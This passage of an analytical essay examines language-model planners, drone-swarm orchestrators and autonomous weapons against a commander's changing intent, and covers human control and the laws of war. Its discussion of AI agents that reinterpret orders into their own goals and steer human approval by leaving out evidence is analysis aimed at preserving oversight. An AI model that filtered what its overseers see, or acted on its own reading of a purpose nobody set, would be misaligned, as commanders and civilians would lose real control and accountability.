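The scoring is a larger problem for judging whether the plans followed the commander's intent. A plan earned ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and for each enemy unit destroyed. It lost ten for each friendly unit lost and for each retreat over a bridge. In Goecks and Waytowich's description, seizing the objective earned no points, even though the mission called for it. Losing a tank to destroy an enemy vehicle scored zero overall, so a commander who needed the force intact for the next day would have ranked the plans differently. Goecks and Waytowich conclude that COA-GPT was better at developing plans aligned with the commander's intent, but the scores show only that it did well under these rules.

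A system can also lose meaning when it translates a sentence into a command. The sample plan in COA-GPT's instructions includes an attack order for an aviation unit, but the command uses the identification number of a mechanized infantry unit. A commander who read only the summary of such a plan would expect aircraft to attack, but the command would send infantry.

COA-GPT also faced a fairly easy enemy, which defended fixed positions and flew a fixed patrol. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder simulated opponent, which predicts where the most important units will go and shifts its defenses to stop them. The paper also divides the planning among several agents, which are language models that plan steps, use tools and act on the results. One explores routes, another assesses the situation, a third coordinates the units, and a validator checks hard constraints before any unit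 moves. The work is divided because a single model may write a plan that reads well but that the units can't physically carry out.

This system raised mission success by 19.4 percent and cut operational cost by 41.7 percent compared with a single model planning in one step, which is good evidence for dividing up the work and checking it. But during each simulation the planner's side follows its plan strictly while the opponent adapts. The results therefore measure how well a plan holds up against that opponent, not how well the planner would cope with a commander who changed the purpose halfway through.

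Software can also interpret an order correctly and then rank the plans badly. Park and colleagues would compare plans by probability of success, expected damage and reliability. If "success" means only that the brigade gets across, a plan that flattens the town could rank first, even though the software correctly recorded at the start that the town should be left standing.

### Taking a correction

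After COA-GPT proposed a plan, a person could correct it in ordinary English. Goecks and Waytowich used the same two corrections throughout their experiment. The first told both aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation. The second sent only the scout to one of the bridges and split the other units, except the aviation, between the two enemy artillery positions. In the example they illustrate, the model applied the second correction and kept the aviation on its new target. Following a commander's changing intent requires, in part, changing only what the correction covers.

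However, these corrections specify which units to send where without explaining why, and mission command is supposed to leave those assignments to the subordinate. Goecks and Waytowich interpret the first correction as a sign that the commander wanted to prioritize air superiority, but the model didn't have to infer that. A better test would be to tell the model that air superiority now matters most and see whether it redirects the aviation by itself.

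In *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) imagine a future Army planning system that would accept many more kinds of correction. Staff could tell it to plan an approach from the other direction to avoid being seen, or to raise the importance of one objective relative to another. The reason given in the first instruction is useful because the system could apply it to later parts of the route that nobody mentioned.

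Their fictional staff sergeant can also highlight part of a plan and say "fix that". This is quick, but the model has to infer what is wrong. If the sergeant dislikes a route because it passes the hospital, but the model treats its length as the problem, the new route may be shorter and still pass the hospital.

A model may also apply a correction to only part of a plan. If headquarters cancels the crossing, the model may rewrite the assault but leave the fuel trucks on their way to the bridge. In tests, language models have acted on instructions that had since changed. One precaution is to have the model make a new plan from the revised order instead of editing the old one. This adds little delay when planning takes seconds, but the new plan may also change things that the commander had approved and that neighboring units were relying on. The software would need to show what had changed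 between the two plans, much as a fragmentary order does.

### From one plan to a fleet

Military interest has grown a good deal since COA-GPT. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists American projects including Defense Llama, a version of Meta's language model that the company Scale AI adapted for military planning in 2024, and Thunderforge, which uses agents for war games and planning. The U.S. commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific began piloting Thunderforge in 2025. Outsiders can't easily tell how well such systems work because, as Park and colleagues note, armies publish few technical details or evaluations.

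In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, opened a competition with up to $100 million in prizes for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's voice, text or touch into instructions for many uncrewed vehicles at once. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose Defense Autonomous Warfare Group is a co-sponsor, said in DIU's announcement (2026) that people should be able to state effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language instead of clicking through menus. According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026), the Pentagon wants any service member to be able to do this, without a specially trained pilot for each drone or boat.

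The competition eliminates companies that fail any of its increasingly difficult rounds. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google's submission was among the successful ones, but that the company withdrew on February 11 after an internal ethics review. On November 19 the Pentagon announced that the program had advanced and that it would publish the results when the challenge was over, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The competition therefore has no public winner or scores yet.

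A fleet adds another point at which the commander's meaning can be lost. Suppose an officer says, "Keep the far bank quiet until dawn." That could mean stopping the enemy from firing or avoiding any fighting that would reveal the crossing, and the two readings call for nearly opposite orders. Even if the orchestrator picks the right reading, it still has to divide the job among the vehicles. If it sends a drone only a patrol area and a list of targets, the drone has no more information about the purpose than one programmed by hand the day before. The orchestrator has to send the reason along with the task so that the drone can adapt after losing contact.

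### A vehicle with a mission of its own

Hepworth and colleagues take the idea of a machine subordinate furthest. In their "meaningful human command" model, a person decides the mission's purpose, the acceptable risk and when the machine must report, but leaves the machine to decide how to carry out the mission. They argue that closer control defeats the point of autonomy, since constant supervision needs a radio link that an enemy can jam and takes time that the unit may not have. The commander remains responsible, as when a human subordinate carries out the order.

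Most of the casualty-evacuation story shows the machine working out options and the commander choosing among them. Enemy air defenses rule out a helicopter, so the commander gives the ground vehicle a spoken order, and the vehicle offers three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered one under trees, and a slow, well-hidden one. It gives estimates for each, including travel time and the chance of detection. The commander tries out a few trade-offs, chooses the covered route, and adds instructions about concealment and detours.

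On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected. It slows down to avoid detection, calculates that this will add 2 or 3 percent to the journey (the limit is 5), and reports this in a short message. The commander agrees. This shows the model's value better than the detour around the fallen tree does, because nobody gave it a rule about dust. It connected the dust to the risk of detection, and that risk to the commander's priority, while staying within its limit.

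Based on this story, Hepworth and colleagues revise the earlier assessment of whether the principles of mission command apply to machines. They change commander's intent and mission orders from "Yes and No" to "Yes", and initiative to "Yes" within bounds, but leave mutual trust at "No". However, they wrote the story and chose how capable its vehicle would be. They also acknowledge that researchers measure shared understanding only from the human side, and that nobody has properly defined a machine's understanding, let alone measured it. The vehicle would still need its intent in a form that a machine can act on, so its software would still need the formal languages for orders.

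The case for interpretation is stronger if the model can't change its own limits. It could read the order, propose routes and respond to dust, while a separate check like the one Oktenli describes enforced the distance from the hospital and the need for permission to fire. If the model misread the purpose, it might still waste a night or go to the wrong bridge, and either could get people killed, but it couldn't override the limit protecting the hospital.

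### Plans that hide a decision

A polished plan can hide an unresolved question. Suppose the brigade can't both cross by dawn and keep the town standing. A human staff might argue about this for half an hour and then wake the commander. A language model can produce a complete plan in seconds, with a job for every unit and an unstated decision to sacrifice the town. The officers who check the plan will look at the routes and timings, because those are written down.

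Studying the plans may also take up the staff's night. McDowell and colleagues' fictional sergeant describes an earlier job as "pretty intense", because new plans kept arriving and the team had to know them well enough to make a recommendation on any one. In this scene, which was meant as an attractive picture of the future, the team spends its time keeping up with the machine's options and has little left for the commander's problem.

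McDowell and colleagues recognize part of this danger. They argue that when armies repeat things, say them in several forms, and work out ideas in groups, it helps people under stress understand the situation and trust each other. These habits look inefficient, and they argue that new technology often replaces them.

Supporters can reply that human staffs leave important things out too, as Klein found. They can also require software to do things that tired officers tend to skip, such as listing every question the order left open and offering plans that answer those questions differently. The ground vehicle's three routes do this well. They trade exposure for speed to different degrees, so choosing among them settles a question of priorities. COA-GPT's instructions also required its plans to differ significantly, but three plans can differ in which bridges they use and still all sacrifice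 the town.

This answers the complaint about hidden choices better than the complaint about the staff's attention. Holding back detailed plans until the commander has settled the open questions might help with both. An experiment could check this by giving several staffs an order with a conflict buried in it, letting half of them use a planner, and counting how many in each group take the conflict to the commander before they issue orders.

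### Having the machine explain the order back

Armies call a restatement like the one Sherman sent Grant a back brief. In Schadd and colleagues' tool, the representation that the commander sees serves as a back brief. Hepworth and colleagues' vehicle gives one before it leaves, confirming the mission, route and main constraints.

The vehicle's back brief omits what later matters most, though it sounds reasonable. It doesn't cover what the vehicle will do if it needs a longer detour and can't reach the commander. A commander who heard "I'll take it anyway" could have objected before the vehicle left. A useful back brief therefore has to cover what the machine will do when things go wrong. The commander can test it with one or two unexpected problems ("The north bridge is down. Now what?"), as Orvis and colleagues had soldiers do with their leaders.

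Fluency is also a problem here, because a language model can restate an order well and then produce a plan that ignores it. The back brief is more trustworthy if the software generates it from the same stored goals and weights that it uses to rank the plans. The sentence "One more vehicle across is worth two houses" is ugly, but a commander would notice the trade-off in it.

After a change of intent, the back brief can be short. At the river it might say that the crossing is off, the company will now destroy the bridge instead of holding it, the fuel trucks are turning back, and the limit around the hospital still applies. A commander can check that in ten seconds and may notice something missing that was never in the written order. (DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a more ambitious program called In the Moment, which tries to match software to particular human decision makers.)

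Even a ten-second exchange with the commander is too slow for a ship's missile defenses, and a drone out of radio range can't communicate with the commander at all. In those cases the commander has to question the machine before the mission, including about how long it will keep following the last order it received.

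## The case for leaving the interpretation of intent to people

A staff officer who reads "keep the town standing" has to decide how much delay to accept to save the town. Written directives move that decision to the days before the battle, and a language model may make it while drafting a plan. Some scholars and soldiers think people should keep making it during the battle, however good machines become at supplying information.

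### Prediction and judgment

The best-known version of this case comes from Avi Goldfarb, who studies the economics of technology, and Jon Lindsay, who studies international security. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they argue that AI makes people more important in war because it makes one part of a decision easier, which raises the value of the other parts. They had already set out the steps of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020).

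The argument divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means using available information to fill in what is missing, such as whether a blurry shape is a tank or when the enemy's reserve will reach the river. The argument counts nearly every success of modern AI as prediction, including translation and the game of Go. Judgment means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, the short version of the argument in The National Interest, uses the example of rain. Software can forecast it, but somebody has to decide whether staying dry is worth carrying an umbrella.

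Suppose software predicts that shelling a town gives a brigade a 90 percent chance of crossing the river by dawn but leaves the town in ruins. A quieter plan gives a 60 percent chance and leaves the town intact. If a crossing is worth 1 and an intact town is worth *v*, shelling scores 0.9 and the quieter plan scores 0.6 + *v*, so the quieter plan is better whenever *v* is more than 0.3. Better sensors might correct the 90 to 85, but they can't measure *v*. If headquarters decides at midnight that it needs the town as a base, *v* goes up, although every prediction about the crossing stays the same.

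Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the demand for judgment to rise as prediction becomes easier. An army that can make a thousand predictions a day needs somebody to decide what to do about each one.

There is an exception, which they acknowledge. If people can state in advance exactly what to do in each case, one act of judgment can cover thousands of predictions, and the machine can carry on alone. Some medical diagnoses lead straight to a standard treatment. Others, such as diabetes or depression, leave the doctor to weigh the details of each patient's life. Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military work in a similar way:

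| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines do well: logistics, administration | Automation is risky: a weapon told exactly what to attack misidentifies it |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together: intelligence, planning | People do better: strategy, command |

They think war mostly lacks both good data and clear goals. They describe defining objectives and limits, which is nearly the same as writing a commander's intent, as the supreme act of judgment in command. They also point out that when objectives change, the data an army has collected may stop being relevant, and it takes a person to see when and why.

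Lindsay went further in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), which takes eight conditions that favor automation from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell and compares them with war. Two of them bear on changing intent: the task should have clear goals that a machine can get feedback on, and whatever the machine has learned shouldn't change quickly. In war, goals are disputed and keep shifting. Lindsay adds that if AI speeds up war, it will undermine one of the conditions it needs. Lindsay also thought automation suited tasks without long chains of reasoning or much background knowledge, but that condition is now dated because language models handle a good deal of both.

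Goldfarb and Lindsay expect junior soldiers to assess the machine's data, decide whether its predictions serve the mission, and reprogram it when something unforeseen happens. They borrow General Charles Krulak's phrase "the strategic corporal", for a junior leader whose small decisions have large political effects, and they want this corporal to be a talented hacker as well. An army would probably struggle to find enough people with both sets of skills.

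### Predicting somebody else's judgment

The commander who gives the order makes a judgment about the town's value. A company commander who receives the order has to work out what value that commander would choose. This is a guess about missing information, so it counts as prediction under Goldfarb and Lindsay's definition. Their argument is therefore a much stronger case for keeping a person in the commander's job than in the subordinate's.

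Those who would leave interpretation to people could reply that a machine would have very little data for predicting a commander's choices. A battalion commander may have to choose between a crossing and a town only once in a career. A machine could learn from other commanders, but they may not share this commander's unwritten assumptions.

One reason to leave the interpretation of intent to people is that the commander sometimes hasn't decided what to do. For example, until a scout reports that a bridge is down, the commander may never have thought about giving up a town to gain a crossing, so there is no decision for a machine to predict. If the machine supplies an answer anyway, it makes the choice itself. A human subordinate who did the same would also be making the choice, but the army gave that person the rank and authority to make it.

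### What speed leaves out

Goldfarb and Lindsay's four parts roughly match the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a cycle familiar to soldiers that the American fighter pilot John Boyd devised. In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), James Johnson of the University of Aberdeen argues that the loop depends on orientation, by which Boyd meant the picture of the world that people form from their culture, experience and circumstances. Johnson thinks this is the important part of the loop, though many people remember Boyd for the advice to go around it faster than the enemy.

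Orientation affects what people notice as well as what they decide. A scout who grew up in a town like the one at the river might notice that nobody has lit a stove this morning and wonder where the families have gone. Software that scans for vehicles isn't designed to detect the absence of chimney smoke.

Johnson worries that commanders in a hurry will leave interpreting intent to machines, because people under pressure tend to accept what a machine tells them. Mission command already offers another way to act quickly, since a subordinate who understands the commander's purpose needn't stop to ask. Boyd wanted the quick rhythm of small units to fit inside the slower rhythm of the headquarters above them. Annett and Giordano want to use signal processing for something similar, but Boyd relied on trust between people to keep the two rhythms together.

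Better surveillance may also lead generals to run small fights from far away. Junior officers under these "tactical generals" get little practice at reading a situation, which they will have to do alone when the enemy jams the radios. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) similarly argue that officers develop judgment by exercising it, so those who mostly accept software's recommendations may never develop much. They want military academies to train officers to challenge the software and to keep a way of working without it.

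A language model that reads a new order alongside the night's reports fits poorly with Johnson's description of algorithms as fixed in advance and cut off from their surroundings. It might even ask about the stoves if a scout mentioned them. The worry about practice is a stronger objection because it applies even if the machine does its job well. The problem may even grow as machines improve and officers have fewer reasons to overrule them. But this is a prediction about officers, and an army could test it by comparing how two groups of lieutenants perform without the software, when only one group has trained with it.

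### The hostage in the truck

Jovana Davidovic, of the Peace Research Institute Oslo, makes a case more directly about language-model agents. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) covers the steps from finding a target to striking it, especially data fusion, which combines reports from many sensors into one picture. Davidovic admits that it is unclear how much armies use such agents for this work. For example, she sees no public evidence that the agents run Lattice, the defense company Anduril's system for connecting sensors and weapons.

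In her main example, a commander in the middle of an operation says that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage and asks which one. Older software could look only for things its programmers had anticipated. An agent can work from the commander's sentence, find that three cameras picked up a little blue that matches the hostage's clothes, and estimate which truck is most likely to be carrying the hostage.

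A changing intent calls for that kind of flexibility. But the agent has also decided that the blue matters, which cameras to trust and when to stop looking. Those decisions may determine whether the hostage lives if the commander then attacks the trucks that the agent rated as empty.

In another example, an agent is ordered to "maintain air superiority over sector 7". It divides the order into smaller goals, such as watching the area, identifying threats and coordinating interceptors, and reorders them as soon as a new radar track appears. The commander may have given the order so that helicopters could collect the wounded. If the agent sent its interceptors after a distant track and left the helicopters unprotected, it might still be maintaining air superiority, but it would be failing to serve the commander's purpose.

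Davidovic traces both the usefulness and the danger to the same four features:

| Feature | Why a commander would want it | What people no longer decide |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | The agent sends another drone to look without asking | When the evidence is good enough, and when to call a person |
| Interpretation | It reads video, intercepted messages and a spoken order together | What conflicting reports mean |
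| Goal-setting | It breaks an order into smaller goals and reorders them | What the order requires now |
| Memory | It treats a quiet area as dangerous because a similar pattern came before an ambush | Which past events matter |

Davidovic then sets a seemingly low bar for human control, which is that human judgment should at least help explain why a strike hit one target and not another. That choice depends heavily on how the data was combined and interpreted. If an agent did most of this, she concludes, human judgment no longer explains the outcome, and a person's sign-off is little more than "window-dressing".

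One might object that the commander's intent still explains a lot, since the agent was looking for a hostage only because the commander asked. Davidovic answers that the agent also processes the intent by turning it into goals of its own. Testers could probably measure whether this breaks the connection. They could give the agent different orders while keeping its data and memory the same, and then give it one order with different memories from earlier missions. If its choice of targets changes with the order in the ways the commander would want, and the memories make little difference, the commander's intent explains a good deal. Davidovic is right if the choice depends more on the memories.

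### Where people might still come in

Davidovic considers whether the judgment that developers and testers use before an agent is deployed could be enough. She agrees that people needn't decide every step, but argues that an agent that rewrites its goals and draws on past missions may end up too far from anything the developers or the commander chose. Her point about memory is persuasive, since an agent that testers approved in March may behave differently by June.

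The argument is less persuasive about the rules for when to call a person. Davidovic argues that even if developers write these rules in code, a language model will have to interpret them. That is true only if developers route the rules through the model, which a separate authority check like Oktenli's would avoid. Davidovic also recommends building parts that no language model interprets, which suggests the problem has at least a partial engineering solution.

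A person could also watch the agent while it works. Davidovic replies that no one could keep up, so the person would need a second agent to watch the first. The person would then be judging whether the agents were working normally rather than whether the truck held a hostage, and Davidovic leaves open whether such oversight would be enough. Davidovic must be right that no one could keep up with thousands of sensor readings. But the agent over sector 7 might have only a dozen goals at a time, and its developers could make it stop for approval before it dropped or added one. Each stop would take time, and saving time is a large part of the reason for using the agent.

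Finally, requiring a person to approve each strike may not be enough, because the machine can influence the decision through what it leaves out. Davidovic compares this to a police officer who tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the murder and that the suspect owns the right type of gun. The officer leaves out a video that supports the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor signs the charge, but the officer's omission explains why an innocent person ended up in court. Johnson cites a similar warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a machine gains power over people by selecting what they see.

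This is her strongest reply, though a careful prosecutor would have asked about an alibi. Final approval is worth more if the person giving it has time to examine the original data and can see what the agent discarded.

The story is also a problem for Davidovic's argument. Commanders have always depended on what their staffs chose to show them, and few people would say that their wars lacked human judgment. She could answer that in those cases the explanation leads to another person, whom a court can question as it can question the police officer. That seems a fair answer, but it makes the argument about responsibility and gives no reason to think that the agent would understand the order less well than the staff did.

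In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) point out another risk: if headquarters learns the results of a strike through the same software that recommended it, the software's reports can seem to confirm its original mistake. A system with the wrong boundaries for the town might keep reporting that the town was standing.

Davidovic considers a ban on such agents unrealistic. Although she defends human judgment, she advises governments to stop relying on it as a central safeguard in the parts of the kill chain where it can't work, and to put more effort into testing, guardrails and limits on how far a person may be from the outcome.

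### One decision in Khowst

Most of this argument is theoretical, but *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes an actual decision from August 2009, when Ramos was leading a platoon of U.S. Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight, the platoon had taken casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet, and smoke from a burning ammunition cache was drifting up the ridge.

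Intercepted radio messages indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and getting closer. Snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos trusted these soldiers and authorized them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one of them by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and took responsibility for it.

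Ramos uses this story to argue for keeping people in charge of lethal decisions in close ground combat. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in open ocean or at high altitude, where there is little to confuse them. On a street, a child crouching by the road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and he thinks soldiers can use the context to tell which. He also thinks AI might have helped in 2009 by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions.

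Ramos deserves credit for choosing this story, because it is an odd one to use in defense of human judgment. Nothing suggests that he misunderstood what his commander wanted. The mistake was about who was at a particular place, which Goldfarb and Lindsay would call a mistake of prediction. It was more convincing because the reports agreed, but agreement is much weaker evidence when the people reporting may all be making the same mistake. The story is therefore decent evidence for giving leaders machines that look for contradictions, but weak evidence that a person would interpret the order better than a machine. Ramos did clearly provide somebody who could answer for the decision within minutes.

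### People misread orders too

A fair comparison has to measure AI against how soldiers actually perform. The defense research organization CNA (2018) describes a helicopter crew that took aim at a convoy carrying women and children because the crew thought it was preventing an attack. CNA also reports that friendly fire caused 17 percent of U.S. casualties in the major combat operations in Iraq in 2003. It concludes that having a person pull the trigger won't eliminate the risk to civilians.

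A tired or frightened officer may also forget the purpose of an operation. In Shattuck's experiment, which involved no real danger, company commanders matched their battalion commander's intent in only 34 percent of episodes on the stricter count. Like Davidovic's agents, officers break orders into smaller goals, reorder them, and draw on memories their commander doesn't know about, and mission command depends on their doing so.

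CNA found that making decisions earlier worked better. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan changed its procedures so that soldiers had fewer critical decisions to make under pressure. This supports writing limits in advance, though humans made those earlier decisions too.

Defenders of human interpretation can reply that human errors at least vary. One lieutenant may misread an order that another reads correctly, but if a whole brigade uses the same model, it may make the same mistake everywhere at once. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call this "algorithmic monoculture", and it is a good reason to compare the worst failures of human and AI interpretation as well as their average error rates.

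### Wrong in principle, or unsafe for now?

Some critics write as though no improvement could make delegation acceptable. Ramos holds that AI computes and doesn't judge, so more data won't help. Elke Schwarz, in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), holds that responsibility in war remains a human matter. She may well be right, but that doesn't mean a person must do all the interpreting. Commanders are already responsible for orders that subordinates interpret, and they could also be responsible for a machine's interpretation, provided they knew enough about the machine to make that fair.

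A ban in principle would also get people killed if a machine someday misread orders half as often as officers did. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) warns against mistaking obedience to rules for judgment, but also says that restraint can be ethically problematic when it leads to harm that a leader could have avoided.

Davidovic's own conclusion is narrower, covering some agents in lethal uses under "current and foreseeable conditions", and it holds only if ethical use requires human judgment. Goldfarb and Lindsay's conclusion depends on war lacking good data and clear goals, and how much it lacks them varies greatly between operating an air-defense battery and fighting in a street.

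The argument from principle is most convincing for choices the commander hasn't made. However good a machine is at prediction, that skill doesn't give it the authority to decide what a town is worth. When the commander has made the choice and only the facts have changed, as when the north bridge falls but the southern one still stands, the objection is about safety, and good enough test results could answer it. But a machine has to tell these two situations apart, and officers often fail to do so.

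## The dispute over how much human control the rules should require

Suppose the drone over the far bank never receives the order calling off the crossing, and it destroys a truck, killing a family sheltering behind it. The drone may have worked as its designers promised. Governments have to decide whether and on what terms armies may use such weapons before anyone knows how reliably machines follow changed orders.

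Most governments at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons want a treaty that obliges every army to keep a minimum of human control. So does the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war. They argue that an artillery officer chooses a target, a place and a time, while a person who launches an autonomous weapon chooses a type of target, an area and a period, and finds out afterward what it hit. They think existing law needs additional rules for people who use autonomous weapons, and that the same rules should bind everybody.

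The United States has relied on national policy since 2012. Its directive requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and senior officials review many new autonomous weapons. American diplomats have explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. A gun that shoots down missiles heading for a ship needs a different level of human judgment from a drone that hunts vehicles near a town.

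The Pentagon's current leaders want to move faster. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment". On this view, people who ask for more safeguards are comparing new AI with a safe alternative that doesn't exist, and waiting for a better model also gets people killed if the enemy's software finds guns in one minute and yours takes ten.

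### What "meaningful" control would involve

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It caught on partly because few governments wanted to oppose it. The phrase leaves open two questions raised in Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*. Does a person control a fleet of drones that they can watch but can't stop in time? Does an operator control a strike after approving a recommendation whose reasoning they can't follow?

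The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the best-known answer in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They arrived at two conditions by adapting a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, requires its actions to lead back to at least one of its designers or users who understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

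At the river, the two conditions can come apart:

| | Somebody understood the drone and answers for it | Nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| **It responds to the new order** | It turns back, as the officer who launched it had seen it do in training | It drops the right targets, but nobody who deployed it could have predicted that |
| **It doesn't respond** | The officer knew that jamming could block a recall, and launched it anyway | It attacks under the old order, and its operator had assumed it would come home |

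Only the officer who had seen the recall work in training has meaningful human control.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each strike, so an unattended weapon could in principle meet both. An officer who approves whatever appears on a screen adds nothing to tracking. The account is therefore more useful than a simple rule requiring a human in the loop, but it is also harder to check.

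A drone that attacks tanks all night, while its commander wants tanks attacked, may be responding to the commander's reasons, as the first condition requires, or working through a target list that happens to agree with them. Observers can tell which it is doing only if the commander's reasons change.

Tracking is a hard condition to meet, because a weapon beyond radio range fails it as soon as the commander's purpose changes, however good its software. Its designers can only limit how long the failure lasts.

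The relevant reasons include the law and the interests of civilians as well as the commander's own reasons, so a weapon that began shelling a hospital because its commander's intent changed would fail the test even though it obeyed. The account is less helpful when two legitimate reasons conflict, as when a brigade wants a bridge destroyed but a company still has wounded soldiers on the far side.

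### The duty to call off an attack

Three principles in the law of war govern attacks. Distinction allows soldiers to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm it may be expected to cause would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires soldiers to do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce the harm to civilians.

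The usual text for the duty to call off an attack is Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack already under way if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military objective or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the ICRC considers this duty customary law, which also binds states that haven't ratified the treaty.

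The article is the closest that the law comes to a rule about changing circumstances, but it doesn't mention a commander's change of mind. Here is how it would apply to the four kinds of change at the river:

| What changes | At the river | Does the law require the attack to stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The hospital has moved its patients into the building beside the target | Yes, once it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive |
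| Priorities | An intact bridge now matters more than crossing by dawn | Seldom |
| Limits on force | The commander bans artillery on both banks | Not under this article, though soldiers must still obey the order |
| Purpose | The crossing is off | Only if the attack now gains too little to justify the civilian harm |

The last case is less obvious than the first. Suppose an attack on enemy guns will probably kill two farmers in the house next door. If a brigade is about to cross within range of the guns, destroying them might save hundreds of soldiers, and a commander could reasonably judge that the farmers' deaths wouldn't be excessive. If the crossing is then cancelled, the guns threaten far fewer people, and the same strike may now be illegal even though the guns, the house and the farmers haven't moved.

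The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) makes the general point that destroying identical objects can bring a different advantage as the wider military situation changes. A drone would need a message from headquarters to take account of that change, as it would for any change of purpose.

Lawyers disagree about who has to notice that an attack should stop. The article addresses some precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but the part about canceling an attack doesn't specify who must do it. Some lawyers conclude that the rules on precautions don't require human judgment in targeting, so a machine that checks well enough would comply. The ICRC replies that legal duties fall on people. It says machines may carry out technical tasks, but a person has to judge whether those tasks are enough to make the attack lawful. In 2019 the governments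 in the UN talks agreed that human judgment is essential for lawful use, but that agreement leaves open when someone has to exercise it.

They also disagree about when an attack begins. The ICRC says it begins when a person activates the weapon. On that view, a commander must be satisfied before launch that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time until it shuts down. The duty to call off the attack would also last for the whole flight. If the attack begins only when the weapon picks a target, that duty may last a second or two, too short for anyone to act on it.

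### How the Red Cross applies the law

The ICRC concludes that an autonomous weapon should attack only things whose legal status will probably stay the same between launch and strike. Enemy radars and warships are military by nature. A bridge or a truck is civilian until an army's use of it makes it a military objective, and it can become civilian again.

People are even harder to target lawfully, because a soldier who is a lawful target can become a protected person within seconds by surrendering or losing consciousness. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because Belgium and France treat it as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a serious risk of breaking the law.

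Its view of precautions implies that writing a commander's intent into a machine before battle is not enough by itself, because the duty to cancel an attack continues after launch. An army also cannot use the weapon's speed as an excuse. If a slower weapon would have let a person call off the strike, the law may require the army to use the slower one. A directive like Devitt's could still be one of the precautions, but the army would also need a working way to recall the weapon wherever that was feasible.

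The ICRC wants designers to let the user monitor a weapon and switch it off. If that isn't possible, it wants the weapon to be able to destroy or disable itself, with a backup that shuts it down when it "no longer serves the military purpose" for which it was launched. This is nearly a rule against weapons acting on a commander's outdated intent, though the backup would probably have to be a timer if the weapon is out of contact.

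The idea of requiring human control is older than radio-controlled weapons. A 1907 convention on naval mines required unanchored mines to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them.

A short timer helps because fewer things change in a short time. Suppose a commander's intent changes at random, on average once every 12 hours. The chance of at least one change during a flight of *t* hours is then

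1 − e^(−*t*/12)

The formula gives about 4 percent for a half-hour flight and more than 99 percent for a three-day patrol. It is only a rough guide, because real changes cluster around crises, but it shows why the ICRC wants limits on duration. The ICRC also wants limits on the area and number of strikes, and would restrict autonomous weapons to places without civilians.

Under these limits, an enemy could wait out a weapon's time limit, and long undersea patrols would become difficult unless the vessel could surface for orders. Forces fighting in towns would have to do without autonomous weapons almost entirely. The ICRC replies in part that armies already accept most of these limits. By its account, they generally use such weapons against missiles, radars and ships, usually with no civilians around and nearly always with an operator who can intervene. It worries that they are now moving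 away from those practices.

ICRC (2026) argues that a weapon may be indiscriminate by nature if machine learning changes how it works after activation, because its user can no longer predict or explain what it will do. This argument could rule out a drone that learns during a battle to follow its commander better. A new order also changes what a drone does, but the user chooses that change.

In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the International Committee of the Red Cross wrote that the principle of human control should guide a treaty even if the text never lists it as a requirement, a more flexible position than its allies might expect. Limits on targets, time and place would provide much of that control, and an inspector can check a weapon's timer more easily than an officer's state of mind.

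### What happened in Geneva

The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states can adopt new rules only if none of them objects. The states began discussing autonomous weapons there in 2014. In recent years, a group of government experts has tried to agree on the elements of an "instrument", which could be either a binding treaty or voluntary principles. The group's last two sessions before the review conference were in March and late summer 2026. Fruet (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, counts the Geneva talks among several major disarmament meetings that autumn.

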